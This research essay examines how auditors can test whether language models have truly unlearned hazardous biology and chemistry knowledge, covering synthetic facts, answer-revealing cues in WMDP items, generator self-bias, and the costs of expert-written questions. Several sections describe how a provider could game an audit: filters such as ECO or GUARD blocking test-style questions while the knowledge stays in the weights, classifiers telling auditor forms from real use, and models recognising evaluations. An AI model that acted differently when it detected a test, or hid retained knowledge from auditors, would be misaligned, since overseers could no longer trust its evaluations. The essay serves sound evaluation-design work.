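The third source avoids disputes over the right answer. If testers use a program to pair random names with random years, as Deeb and Roger did in 2024, they know the exact answer to every question, can make as many facts as they like, and can be sure that no other document contains them.

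The program can also calculate how often a model without the facts would guess right. Suppose it draws each year from a range of 100. A clean model would then answer 1% of the questions correctly, and it would get at least one right on a 59-item form 45% of the time. If the auditor allows two right answers, the chance of failing a clean model drops to 2%. Nobody can do this calculation for a question about a real virus. It only partly works for TOFU's invented authors, because their biographies follow guessable patterns.

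The drawback is that somebody has to plant the facts. Chew and colleagues found that their models lost facts about invented people and landmarks faster than facts about real ones. They suggest that facts added by fine-tuning stay relatively isolated, while facts from the main training are connected to much else the model has learned.

Hu and colleagues' comparison of unlearning methods contains a similar contrast. One of their tests used Hubble, a set of eight-billion-parameter models that a team including three of the same researchers had trained from scratch, with and without the passages to be forgotten, so the facts to forget were part of the main training. NPO lowered the average probability of the right answer on TOFU to 0.29. On Hubble's passages about people and places, where 1 means that the model reproduces the text fully, NPO lowered the score only from 1.00 to 0.96, while the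 retrained reference scored 0.12. GradDiff reached 0.00 on TOFU and 0.99 on Hubble. An auditor who had approved either method because of its TOFU result would have been wrong about how well it worked on Hubble. The way the models learned the facts is only one possible reason for the difference, since the two tests use different models and measures, and different settings might have helped.

Researchers can keep exact answers and avoid fine-tuning by including the invented facts in the main training data, as Hubble does with its inserted passages. *Behemoth* (2026) trains models only on synthetic data, which gives complete control over the facts they learn but makes them very different from a commercial chatbot. In both cases, writing the questions costs almost nothing, but training the models is expensive. A provider could have its method tested this way before using it on a real product,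 but the result wouldn't show what pathogen knowledge remains in the product.

### When the provider has the generator too

Shah and colleagues released their generator as a software package, and LUCID's code is also public. Public code lets outsiders check a test, but it also lets a provider run the generator before the auditor does and add every question it produces to the forget set.

The variation between runs offers some protection, but probably not much. Suppose one run gives the provider 78% of the facts that the auditor's run will use, a figure borrowed from the share of RWKU's questions that Shah and colleagues' graphs covered. If runs were independent, three of them would miss only about 1% of the auditor's facts, and the auditor would need around 300 short-answer items to detect that remainder reliably. In practice, the same obscure facts would tend to escape every run, but they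 would rarely appear in the auditor's run either. The SUITE experiments also showed that training against varied questions carries over to wordings that the provider never saw.

A provider could also suppress everything connected with the target. The graph can reveal this because it contains neighbouring facts that the model should keep. With the 12 methods in Shah and colleagues' experiment, accuracy averaged 62% on facts one link away from the target and 68% on facts two links away. When they merely instructed the model to act as if it no longer knew the person, accuracy one link away fell to 34%. An auditor can make it harder to pass by crude suppression by setting a minimum score for questions about neighbouring facts. However, a provider with the generator can train on those questions too.

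The closest experiment to this contest concerns knowledge that unlearning destroys by accident. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by trial and error to write harmless questions that an unlearned model answers badly. A judge gave 89% of the answers the lowest possible mark. Ko and colleagues then took the provider's role and fine-tuned the unlearned model on these questions, which reduced the share of lowest marks on them to 11%. When they retrained the question writer against the fine-tuned model, it found new questions on which 66% of the answers received the lowest mark.

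A second way of fine-tuning did better, with 0% on the old questions and 15% on the new ones, but it also brought back harmful answers to 90% of the prompts that unlearning was meant to neutralise. In another experiment, the researchers repeated the cycle three times, each time adding 600 newly found questions to the material the model should keep. The share of lowest marks on the next set of questions was 87%, 95% and 92%. These percentages are high partly because the program collects only questions that produced a complete failure during its search. The more important result is that the search kept finding such questions in every round.

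This is somewhat encouraging for an auditor, because practising on one round of questions didn't prepare the model for the next, even though the provider had the generator. But Ko and colleagues were trying to restore knowledge, which a model has to relearn more or less fact by fact. A dishonest provider wants the model to stay silent, a habit that spreads more easily to questions it hasn't practised. I therefore expect a provider to do better against new rounds of a removal test than Ko and colleagues did against theirs.

 

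The question writer in that experiment also had an advantage over a published set of rules because it learned from the answers of the model it was testing. An auditor could do the same with a submitted model by freezing its weights and having a program search for questions that draw out the forbidden facts. The provider could rehearse against its own copy of the program but couldn't know which questions the search would reach. But a program that tries thousands of questions and keeps the successful ones will collect lucky guesses as well as answers based on retained knowledge, so the auditor would have to run the same search on a model known to lack the knowledge and compare the two totals.

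## Experiments on the traces that item writing leaves

The wording of a test item can reveal its answer, and it can also reveal that an auditor wrote it. Cues to the answer raise the score of a model that lacks the knowledge, so an honest provider may fail. A recognisable style lets a dishonest provider lower the score of a model that still has the knowledge. Replacing the questions solves neither problem if the new ones have the same traces, which is a particular risk when one program writes them all.

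### Right answers without the question

The simplest way to look for shortcuts is to delete the question and show a model only the answer options. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this on WMDP's 1,273 biology items with three open models, which scored 55%, 51% and 50%, about twice the score expected from random guessing. All three models answered 405 items (31.8%) correctly, and the researchers excluded these, leaving 868.

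Luck explains only part of that overlap. If the models had guessed independently at those rates, all three would have been right on about 179 items. Memorisation is unlikely to be the main cause, because the training data of one model, Llama 3.3, reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

Experts wrote these items, but they seem to have worded the right answers more fully than the wrong ones, a familiar mistake in school exams. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found that the longest option was correct in 42% of the biology items. O'Brien and colleagues give 46%, perhaps because they measured length or handled ties differently. Options such as "All of the above" were also usually correct. A small Gemma model answered 172 items correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. When Farrell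 and colleagues removed the question from these items, the model still answered 39 of them correctly in every order, and 72 in at least 20 orders.

Some questions contain their own answers. One WMDP cybersecurity item asks what the "max_len" setting does in a program for testing software, and the right answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found this item while investigating a disappointing recovery test. They had made a Llama model unlearn cybersecurity facts and then retrained it on other facts from the same field, as Deeb and Roger did. The longest option was correct for 52% of the 21 items on which accuracy rose again, compared with 14% of the remaining 7. Sondej and Yang suspect that some of the apparent recovery was guessing. The evidence for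 this is weak, because with so few items a difference at least this large in that direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

O'Brien and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on biology papers rewritten with many deliberate errors. They hoped to replace dangerous knowledge with false beliefs, but the models' WMDP scores often rose. False papers shouldn't teach right answers, so the researchers think the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit cues in the items. A model that had lost the facts could therefore fail a multiple-choice recovery test, because retraining can restore its skill at guessing.

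### How shortcuts can fail an honest provider

For hazardous biology, an auditor rarely has a model that is known to lack the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues came close to producing one. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, leaving out documents that contained at least two of about 6,000 listed terms, such as names of viruses and laboratory techniques. This strong filter removed about 8% of the main training documents. In a weaker version, they readmitted flagged documents in the last stage of training if a classifier labeled them harmless. The table shows the percentage of biology items that each model answered correctly.

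| Training data | All items | The 405 guessable items | The other 868 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

If models had to score below 30% to pass, both filtered models would fail by about ten points, although they had never seen most of the relevant documents. A model that knew no biology and always chose the longest option would almost certainly fail too. If that strategy succeeds on 42% of items, the model would pass a 200-item form less than 0.1% of the time.

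Even without the guessable items, the filtered models scored above 25%. They may have used subtler cues, worked some answers out from permitted biology, or learned from documents that the filter missed. To reduce the influence of cues, O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models without showing them the options together. They dropped 197 items that make sense only when the options are visible. For the other 1,076, they measured the probability each model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted for length. The filtered models then scored at about chance. This suggests that much of their advantage over chance in the multiple-choice format probably came from comparing the options, although the new format is also harder for a model that does have the knowledge.

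On a multiple-choice test, a model that suppresses hazardous knowledge can even look safer than one that never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with one that had undergone circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text. The circuit-broken model scored lower on the 868 items. But after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, it quickly regained its hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

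One possible reason is that scrambling also disrupts the model's ability to use cues. Farrell and colleagues noticed that their Gemma model chose option A on 62% of items after RMU, up from 25%. A model that nearly always answers A will score about 25% whatever it knows, as long as the right answers are spread evenly over the four positions.

### Running the check on every form

A generator can run the options-only check automatically before an auditor uses a form:

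1. Several models see the options of each draft item without the question, in several random orders.
2. The program sets aside any item that the models answer correctly much more often than chance would allow.
3. A writer or another model rewrites these items or replaces them, and the new versions go through the same check.
4. The program applies crude rules to the finished form, such as "choose the longest option", and confirms that each succeeds about 25% of the time.

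The last step works even on a short form. If the longest option is correct on 42 of 100 items, the result is almost four standard errors above 25%.

The final check should use a model that took no part in selecting the items. On the 868 items that O'Brien and colleagues kept, the three models' options-only accuracy works out to between 27% and 34%. That is close to chance, but the researchers had removed the items that all three models got right. A different model might still detect cues in the remaining items.

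A model can guess correctly from the options alone without using a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an item with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is about recycling and answer from knowledge. To tell these cases apart, the paper's toolkit asks the model to reconstruct the missing question and counts a shortcut only if the reconstruction doesn't match the original. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the share of items counted as having shortcuts from 83% to 6%. The language model that compares the two questions agreed with human judges 82% of the time.

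The three models that guessed the 405 WMDP items had ordinary training data, so they may have reconstructed some of the questions and answers from real biological knowledge. Removing all 405 could therefore discard some sound items. An auditor could instead run the check on models that lack the knowledge, such as the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues have publicly released. Those models are small, however, and a more capable model may notice cues that they miss. It would be safer to find suspicious items with strong models, then see which of those items the filtered models can also guess.

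The problem is less serious for ordinary benchmarks. Balepur and colleagues ranked 10 language models on 12 tests, and the ranking stayed the same after they removed the items with shortcuts. Those models could answer most of the items without guessing, but a model in a removal test should be able to answer almost none that way, so correct guesses can make up most of its score.

The same audit allows a rough comparison of human and model item writers. Balepur and colleagues found shortcuts in 12% of the items in MMLU, which comes from student exams, and in 31% of those in HellaSwag, a commonsense test that a model generated. On average, the HellaSwag items also broke 42% of the 19 rules that the toolkit takes from research on exam writing, compared with 12% for MMLU. But HellaSwag dates from 2019 and covers different material, so these figures are weak evidence of what a current model would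 write. Exam items have a different weakness because many are already online. The toolkit found 45% of the MMLU items on the web.

Short-answer items have no options to contain cues, but their questions can still contain cues such as "max_len". For generated multiple-choice items, the options-only check takes little enough compute to run routinely. For example, it could have shown whether the options gave away the answers to the 100 biology questions that Diamant and colleagues generated, all of which a small Llama model answered correctly.

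### How a generator's habits affect scores

A form can favour some models even if no item gives its answer away. In *Silencer* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues had seven language models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then take every test. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, so that easy and hard tests were comparable. A model's self-bias is this ratio on its own test minus the ratio on an established test written by people. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 corresponds to about six percentage points.

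Yuan and colleagues then looked for the cause in three further comparisons:

- To isolate style, each model paraphrased the human-written questions and kept their answers. This gave it an advantage of 0.021 in mathematics and 0.006 in language understanding.
- To isolate the choice of topics, OpenAI's o3-mini rephrased and answered the questions that each model had written. The advantage was 0.025 and 0.008.
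- To isolate errors in the answer key, each model supplied the answers to the human-written questions. The advantage was 0.092 and 0.055.

Wrong answers in the key were the main source of self-bias, and style was the smallest. A model that writes a false answer into the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and the scoring counts that mistake as correct. In a removal test, the auditor would read the match as retained knowledge. Having one company's model write the test form might therefore make passing slightly harder for that model than for a competitor's.

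In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich (2025) studied translation, where style can matter more. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write 200 texts in each of several languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated every text into English and were ranked from first to third. When an independent program scored the translations, the models ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on their own texts than on the others'. When each model also graded the translations of its own texts, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first overall.

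The instructions had asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, but this didn't prevent the bias. Even across different topics, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. Xu and colleagues then chose the 50 texts from each model that were least like that model's other texts. Using these instead of a random 50 reduced Gemini's advantage from 0.21 to 0.17 places and GPT-4.1's from 0.24 to 0.20. Claude's small advantage of 0.05 became a slight disadvantage.

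Changing the language had a larger effect. When the models wrote in English and translated the text into Bemba or Aymara, none favoured itself by more than 0.15 places. All three write varied English, but in the less familiar languages each repeated its own patterns. In 22% of Gemini's texts, at least ten four-word sequences were repetitions. Style therefore probably causes little self-bias in English biology items, but an auditor who tests in many languages should expect more.

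These experiments show that a generator's style, topics and mistakes affect scores, but not that any model detected a test. A model can do better on questions that resemble its own text without treating them as an exam. A form with low self-bias can still be recognisable, because a separate classifier could learn a style that has no effect on how well any model answers.

### Filters in front of an unchanged model

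Some unlearning methods already depend on recognising forbidden questions. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, ECO. When its classifier flags a prompt, the system adds noise to the numbers that represent the prompt's words, so the model answers a garbled question. All other prompts pass through unchanged.

ECO doesn't change the model's weights, so all the knowledge is still there. But it lowered one model's score on WMDP biology from 64% to 25% without any loss on MMLU. Liu and colleagues got similar results with models of up to 236 billion parameters, using the noise level they had tuned on a 7-billion-parameter model.

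Liu and colleagues' classifier for WMDP comes closest to showing what a provider could do against a rotating test. They trained it on 300 synthetic questions in place of real ones, along with 1,342 harmless prompts, and held out the WMDP items until the final evaluation. The classifier then flagged every WMDP item. It flagged none of 1,343 new harmless prompts of the kind it had trained on, and 0.47% of 41,297 prompts from 11 general benchmarks. With a threshold tuned on separate data, it missed 0.9% of the WMDP items and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the prompts in both harmless sets.

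A provider that knows the subject of the next form may therefore be able to recognise nearly all of its questions without having seen any of them, just by generating its own examples. False alarms would do the provider little harm, since at a rate of 0.47% the filter would wrongly flag about 4,700 of every million harmless prompts.

*GUARD* (2025), by Deng, Liu and colleagues, also puts a classifier in front of an unchanged model, but changes the answer instead of the question. The classifier uses the model's internal representation of the prompt. If it flags the prompt, the system searches the forget set for the most relevant answer and extracts its key phrases. As the model writes its reply, the system rejects any continuation that contains those phrases or a word close to them in meaning.

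Deng and colleagues tested GUARD on 1% of TOFU's invented authors. In TOFU's statistical comparison, a p-value below 0.05 usually means that a model differs detectably from the retraining reference. The original Llama 2 model had a p-value of 0.0000045. Putting GUARD in front of it raised the p-value to 0.16 and reduced the overlap between its replies and the correct answers from 0.99 to 0.39, close to the reference's 0.41. The model therefore passed a test meant to establish resemblance to a retrained model, even though its weights hadn't changed.

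GUARD depends more on the forget set than ECO does, because it can block only the phrases it finds there. If an auditor asked about a new fact on the same subject, the classifier might flag the question, but the search would return the wrong answer to block. Questions about new facts should therefore work better against this kind of filter than reworded questions.

### Topic or style

The new wording in a fresh test form can get past a filter that has learned the style of exam questions. But if the filter has learned the subject, it will still catch a question about viruses however the auditor rewords it.

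ECO's success with unseen items suggests that it recognised the subject, but the experiment doesn't establish this. In both training and testing, each WMDP question followed the same template, with an introductory line announcing multiple-choice questions about a named subject, followed by the question and four lettered options. The classifier could have learned much of what it needed from that first line. Thaker and colleagues found this kind of dependence on the word "college" in the introductory line of the harmless questions.

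Liu and colleagues also report a version of the WMDP task that they label out-of-distribution, meaning that its prompts differ in kind from those used in training. The classifier missed 27% of the forbidden questions and wrongly flagged 8% of the related harmless prompts and 18% of the general ones. Tuning the threshold cut these false alarms to 1.6% and 0.3%. The classifier had evidently learned something about the subject, since it still caught most of the forbidden questions, but it did considerably worse when the kind of prompt changed.

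That weakening would expose the provider. Suppose the model behind the filter can answer half of the questions in a domain, and the auditor asks 59 short-answer items. If the filter misses 0.9% of them, the model has about a 77% chance of getting every item wrong. If the filter misses 27%, the chance falls to 0.02%. These figures assume that the filter's misses are independent of one another and of which questions the model can answer.

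A filter that recognises the subject blocks ordinary users as well as the auditor, so the product may be reasonably safe for as long as the filter stays in place. The certificate would be wrong about removal but roughly right about what users can get from the service. A filter that recognises only the auditor's style would leave the knowledge available to everyone else. Neither ECO nor GUARD was designed to do this, because their developers were trying to protect users, but a dishonest provider could train a classifier to tell old test forms from real customer questions.

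An auditor can look for such a filter by asking about both forbidden and harmless facts, each in exam style and as an ordinary user would. If the model fails on forbidden facts only in exam style, something is probably reacting to the test. If it fails on them in both styles, the knowledge may be gone or a filter may be blocking the whole subject. More rewording won't show which, so the auditor needs the weights. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has the weights can bypass ECO's classifier. They also report that the classifier reads only the beginning or the end of a long prompt, so an outsider could hide a question by putting harmless text on both sides of it. Checking the whole prompt in overlapping pieces would fix this.

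### Telling a test from real use

The model might also recognise a test itself, without a separate filter. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% by chance. Models have become much more capable since, so the figure for current ones is probably higher.

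Many of the test prompts came from public benchmarks, which often differ from everyday conversation in subject and layout as well as style, so the result isn't a direct estimate of how often a model would recognise an item in a removal test. An auditor's question about virology might be harder to distinguish from a virologist's. Recognition would also matter only if the unlearned model answered differently because of it, which could happen if a provider trained it to do so.

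None of these studies compared how easily a model recognises expert-written, procedurally generated and model-written items on the same subject. Procedurally generated items are probably the easiest to recognise, since a classifier can learn their template from one form and apply it to the next. Model-written items vary more but still share some patterns. For example, GPT-4 gave most of TOFU's first invented authors birth years in the 1970s. Expert-written items may be no harder to recognise if a small team writes them all to the same rules.

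### Making forms harder to recognise

Using several generators has the best evidence, although that evidence concerns self-bias. Yuan and colleagues tried a series of corrections. The models pooled their topic lists, paraphrased one another's questions, and revised their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. The researchers then combined the tests from different models, and in the full method they gave more weight to tests whose results agreed with the combined result. The table shows the average self-bias that remained.

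| Method | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator, no corrections | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Paraphrasing by other models only | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| All three corrections | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| Corrections and combined tests | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Corrections and weighted combination | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Paraphrasing had little effect on its own, but combining the tests removed most of the bias. Some of that reduction is dilution, because when seven models contribute equally, only a seventh of the questions each model answers are its own. The full method also brought the generated tests closer to human-written ones, raising the average correlation between models' scores on the two kinds of test from 0.66 to 0.83 across all settings. It used about 30% more computing.

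Using several generators should also make a form's style less uniform, but it won't hide that style from a determined provider. If the generators are commercial models, the provider can use the same models to produce training examples for its filter.

Rewriting by experts is harder to assess. In Balepur and colleagues' audit, SuperGPQA, which experts wrote with the help of language models, had the fewest writing flaws of any test not drawn from student exams. Rewriting by models alone went less well. When three language models tried to repair TruthfulQA items, the share with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half acquired a new flaw.

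Changes that make a test harder can also damage it. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by language models to make MMLU more difficult. Using their toolkit, Balepur and colleagues found that the share of items with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In a removal test, an extra correct option helps the provider, because a model that knows the fact may choose the option that the key marks as wrong. Fewer writing flaws make the score more accurate, but Balepur and colleagues didn't measure whether expert rewriting makes items harder to recognise.

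The most direct way for an auditor to counter a filter that reacts to exam style is to phrase questions as real users do. If the auditor's questions look like customers' questions, the provider can't block one without blocking the other. ECO's misses on unfamiliar kinds of prompt support this only indirectly. Real questions about dangerous biology are scarce, and the provider usually holds them. An auditor could instead ask biologists to write each question as they would to a chatbot, with the abbreviations, missing context and follow-up messages of an ordinary conversation.

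The auditor can test a form before using it, whatever method produced its items. The auditor trains a classifier to tell items in earlier forms from real user questions on the same subjects, then applies it to the new form. The subjects must match because otherwise the classifier could succeed by recognising the subject alone. The share of new items that the classifier fails to recognise is a rough estimate of *q*, the chance that a provider fails to recognise a check question. This estimate is probably too high, because the provider may have a better classifier and far more examples of real use.

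Items that are hard to detect individually can still reveal the auditor if the provider sees the whole form. Suppose a classifier picks the auditor's item from a pair only 60% of the time. If its scores follow a bell curve and the traces in different items are independent, combining 100 items from one account would let it tell the auditor from an ordinary user more than 99% of the time. The auditor should run the same test on whole batches of questions and spread the form over many accounts, mixed with ordinary requests.

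## What expert-written biology and chemistry questions cost

An auditor who uses new questions in every round has to pay biologists and chemists to write them each time. WMDP is the obvious guide to the price. Its 3,668 questions cost over $200,000 to develop, or at least about $55 each. That average covers three subjects, whose questions probably didn't all cost the same.

### What the money bought at WMDP

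Li and colleagues began with threat models, which outline the steps an attacker would have to complete. The biology outline runs from choosing an agent to releasing it, and the chemistry outline from obtaining materials to using a finished weapon. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions about knowledge an attacker might need for these steps. To keep the test safe to publish, they asked about knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a small part of it.

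At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Experts also flagged questions that seemed sensitive, and the team excluded them immediately. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged whether each question in those subjects revealed sensitive information. The team held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Outside lawyers also helped the team assess whether publishing the set would comply with US export controls.

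More than half of the questions, 1,987, are about cybersecurity and didn't go through the two extra reviews. The other 1,681 cover biology (1,273) and chemistry (408). Li and colleagues give only the total cost, $200,000, so the cost of a biology or chemistry question is unknown. If these questions cost twice as much as the cybersecurity ones, they came to about $75 each. If they had accounted for the whole $200,000, they would have averaged $119 each.

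Some of the money may also have paid for questions that are no longer in the test. WMDP had 4,157 questions when Li and colleagues first released it, and it now has about 12% fewer.

### One candidate in seven

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer attempt to write such questions, so far only for bacterial threats. The framework divides an attack into broad categories of activity, then into elements and specific tasks. Each task has a list of queries an attacker might have, and each query leads to one or more prompts for the model.

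Ackerman and colleagues chose this structure because they think a long list of unconnected questions, like WMDP's, can mislead. A model might fail 75% of a test but answer the 25% that together explain how to complete one dangerous task. Ten or twenty questions may also depend on the same piece of knowledge, so that a small change in the model moves the score a lot. They also say WMDP concentrates on sophisticated threats, although attackers with little skill are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. They acknowledge that their own framework is limited because, as far as they know, nobody who develops such tests has ever planned a biological attack, so the writers have to reason from past cases.

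This structure would suit a rotating test, because the auditor could pay for the outline once and then order new prompts for the same tasks each round. Producing usable prompts takes many attempts. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting over 7,000 candidates from web-based prompt generation, red teaming (in which people play the attacker) and existing benchmarks. The researchers removed duplicates, dropped candidates that wouldn't show whether a model gives an attacker extra help, and checked the quality of the rest, which left 1,010, or about one in seven.

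A removal test might keep more of the questions. Ackerman and colleagues wanted questions that ordinary search tools can't answer, but an auditor who only checks whether a model has lost a fact doesn't need to exclude facts that are easy to find online. But rotation makes duplicates a bigger problem, because each new question has to differ from all the earlier ones.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which one frontier model answered the questions and people evaluated its answers. It concludes that the set is a workable and quick way to assess a model's biosecurity risk, find the main sources of that risk and decide what to fix first. This is the developers' own judgement from testing a single model, and it doesn't show how well the questions would detect incomplete unlearning. The pilot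 also needed human graders, which WMDP doesn't, because a program can mark four-choice questions. If an expert needed ten minutes to judge each answer, 1,010 answers would take about 168 hours for every model tested.

### How many writers, and what they earn

Developers of expert-written tests often publish the number of writers but seldom their pay. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) had 14 experts write 107 tasks that test whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, about eight each. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had 42 science olympiad medallists and coaches and 45 research scientists produce over 700 questions, also about eight each. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) used 173 scientists for 750 tasks, about four each. Every one of these scientists had a doctorate and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical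 industry. Another 453 reviewers assessed the finished tasks.

At these rates, 500 new items would take between 60 and 115 writers. Four-choice questions should need fewer writers because they are much shorter than the tasks in these tests. A LifeSciBench task has 25 marking criteria on average, and a research problem in FrontierScience should take a scientist at least three to five hours to solve.

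Reviewers also reject a lot of work. For *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a set of 149 tasks about laboratory procedures, at least two scientists with doctorates rated every task, and only tasks with one of the top two ratings on four measures were kept. Wang and colleagues discarded any question on which the writer and the reviewer couldn't agree. They also discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's own models answered correctly.

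A removal test needs questions that the original model can answer, because a wrong answer is otherwise no evidence of unlearning. The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, is much harder than this requires. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on its questions in their own specialities. Questions that hard are presumably expensive to write and check, and an auditor would waste them on a model that never knew the answers. Easier questions will often be enough for a removal test, so writers may have to discard fewer drafts.

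The clearest pay figure comes from test takers. For *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) paid biologists $200 per finished task in molecular biology or laboratory automation, with a limit of five hours per task. The biologists worked 175 hours in total, which comes to about $40 an hour. At that rate, $55 buys less than an hour and a half of expert time, which for a WMDP biology question would have to cover the writing, two quality checks, two sensitivity reviews and a share of the work on threat models. Some contributors may have worked for free or as part of a salaried job, but an auditor can't count on that every quarter.

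SecureBio, the Boston nonprofit that created the Virology Capabilities Test, pays the writers of a practical laboratory test for each completed question. Its guide for contributors does not list the rate, but SecureBio offers $200 to anyone who recruits a specialist who writes at least five questions good enough for the final set. If a recruit supplies exactly five, the referral costs $40 per question, on top of the writer's pay.

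### A budget for rotation

An auditor who replaces the form every quarter with 500 new items, at WMDP's average of $55 each, would pay $27,500 a round and $110,000 a year. The table shows the totals under other assumptions.

| Plan | Cost per round | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items at $55 | $27,500 | $110,000 |
| 500 items at $119 | $59,500 | $238,000 |
| 750 items at $55, of which 500 are usable | $41,250 | $165,000 |
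| The same, with a separate form for each of five providers | $206,250 | $825,000 |
| Models draft, experts review 500 items | $13,300 | $53,300 |
| Models draft, experts review 750 items, of which 500 are usable | $20,000 | $80,000 |

The 750 items include extras to replace those that models can answer through shortcuts. Models could answer nearly a third of WMDP's biology items without seeing the question. If a third of the new items have the same flaw, the auditor has to order 50% more than it needs. Checking for shortcuts before the expert reviews would save part of the extra cost.

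Giving each provider a separate form adds the most to the cost. An auditor might do this if one provider could pass its questions on to another. Testing all five providers on the same day with the same form would avoid most of this expense, although a provider that fails and wants to retake the test would still need a new form.

The last two rows assume that each model-written item gets two accuracy checks of 15 minutes and two sensitivity reviews of five minutes. That is 40 minutes of expert time, or about $27 at $40 an hour. The saving disappears if experts review more than about two drafts in full for each one they accept. A specialist in biological weapons may charge far more than $40 an hour, and at $150 the reviews alone would cost $100 per item.

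Rejection rates for model-written items vary widely. The pipeline behind *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) rejected 4,433 drafts to produce 1,078 middle school questions, an acceptance rate of about one in five. For high school questions, the rate was nearly two in five. Software did the screening, which costs little. If experts had to do it and accepted one draft in five, 500 items would cost about $67,000 a round, more than twice as much as having experts write the items.

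It is uncertain how much of the reviewing a model can take over. The experts who checked the model judge for *ChemExplain* largely agreed with it. All 600 accepted questions in their sample passed by the experts' average scores, and 60 rejected questions got the same average score from the experts as from the judge. If agreement were as close on hazardous subjects, experts could review a sample of 100 items per form for about $2,700. But in Diamant and colleagues' work, model judges wrongly certified biology questions as difficult, so relying on a sample would be risky.

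Drafting items with a language model can also leak them. SecureBio doesn't let its writers use language models, partly to keep the questions out of training data. An auditor that drafted items with a provider's chatbot would be sending the questions to a company it might soon test. To avoid this, the auditor would have to run a capable model on its own computers, and the table doesn't include that cost.

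A shorter test form would lower every figure in the table. Fifty-nine short-answer items per topic are enough to detect a 5% remainder. At that length, WMDP's six biology topics would need 354 items, which would cost about $19,500 a round.

Refusals can waste some of the money spent on questions. Across the 16 set-ups Wintermute and colleagues tested, models or their safety filters refused between 7% and 74% of tasks adapted from legitimate published research. GPT-5.5's filter alone blocked 40%. If a filter blocked that share of a 500-item form, $11,000 worth of questions would give no evidence of what the model knows. Arranging unfiltered access before ordering the items would be cheaper.

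Even $825,000 a year is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. If providers pay for their own certificates, the price of the questions is unlikely to prevent rotation.

### What software can write instead

Some chemistry questions can be written without an expert. Chemists can write a molecule's structure as a line of text, and a program can use that line to calculate many of the molecule's features, such as the fact that caffeine has two rings. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) used algorithms to generate 816 questions in eight categories from molecular structures. *MolecularIQ* (2026) has 5,111 questions about 849 molecules, with answers from a chemistry program called RDKit. It can also select new molecules and compute the answers on demand. Its developers expect people to train models on these tasks, so they provide practice molecules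 and take the test molecules from different structural groups.

Biology has similar questions about DNA and protein sequences. For *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a biologist wrote 20 question templates and a program turned each into 20 variants, giving 400 questions. A program can also check the answers to many of these questions, even when more than one answer would be right.

The 125 troubleshooting questions in the same test, however, depend on laboratory know-how. To write them, experts took real laboratory procedures, some unpublished, and put an error into each one, such as a wrong incubation temperature. They then described the failed result and asked what had gone wrong. A program could easily change the temperature, but someone with laboratory experience has to judge whether the change would clearly ruin the experiment and whether anything else could explain the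 failure.

Computed items would therefore make rotation almost free, but they test whether a model can work with molecular structures, which a removal certificate rarely concerns. Ordinary chemists need that skill, and a provider will want to keep it. Of WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, 127 cover general knowledge of the materials and their properties, and software might compute some of those answers. Most of the others concern practical matters, such as obtaining or purifying materials, that can't be computed from a molecule's structure. An auditor could use computed items mainly to check that unlearning has left the model's knowledge of harmless chemistry intact.

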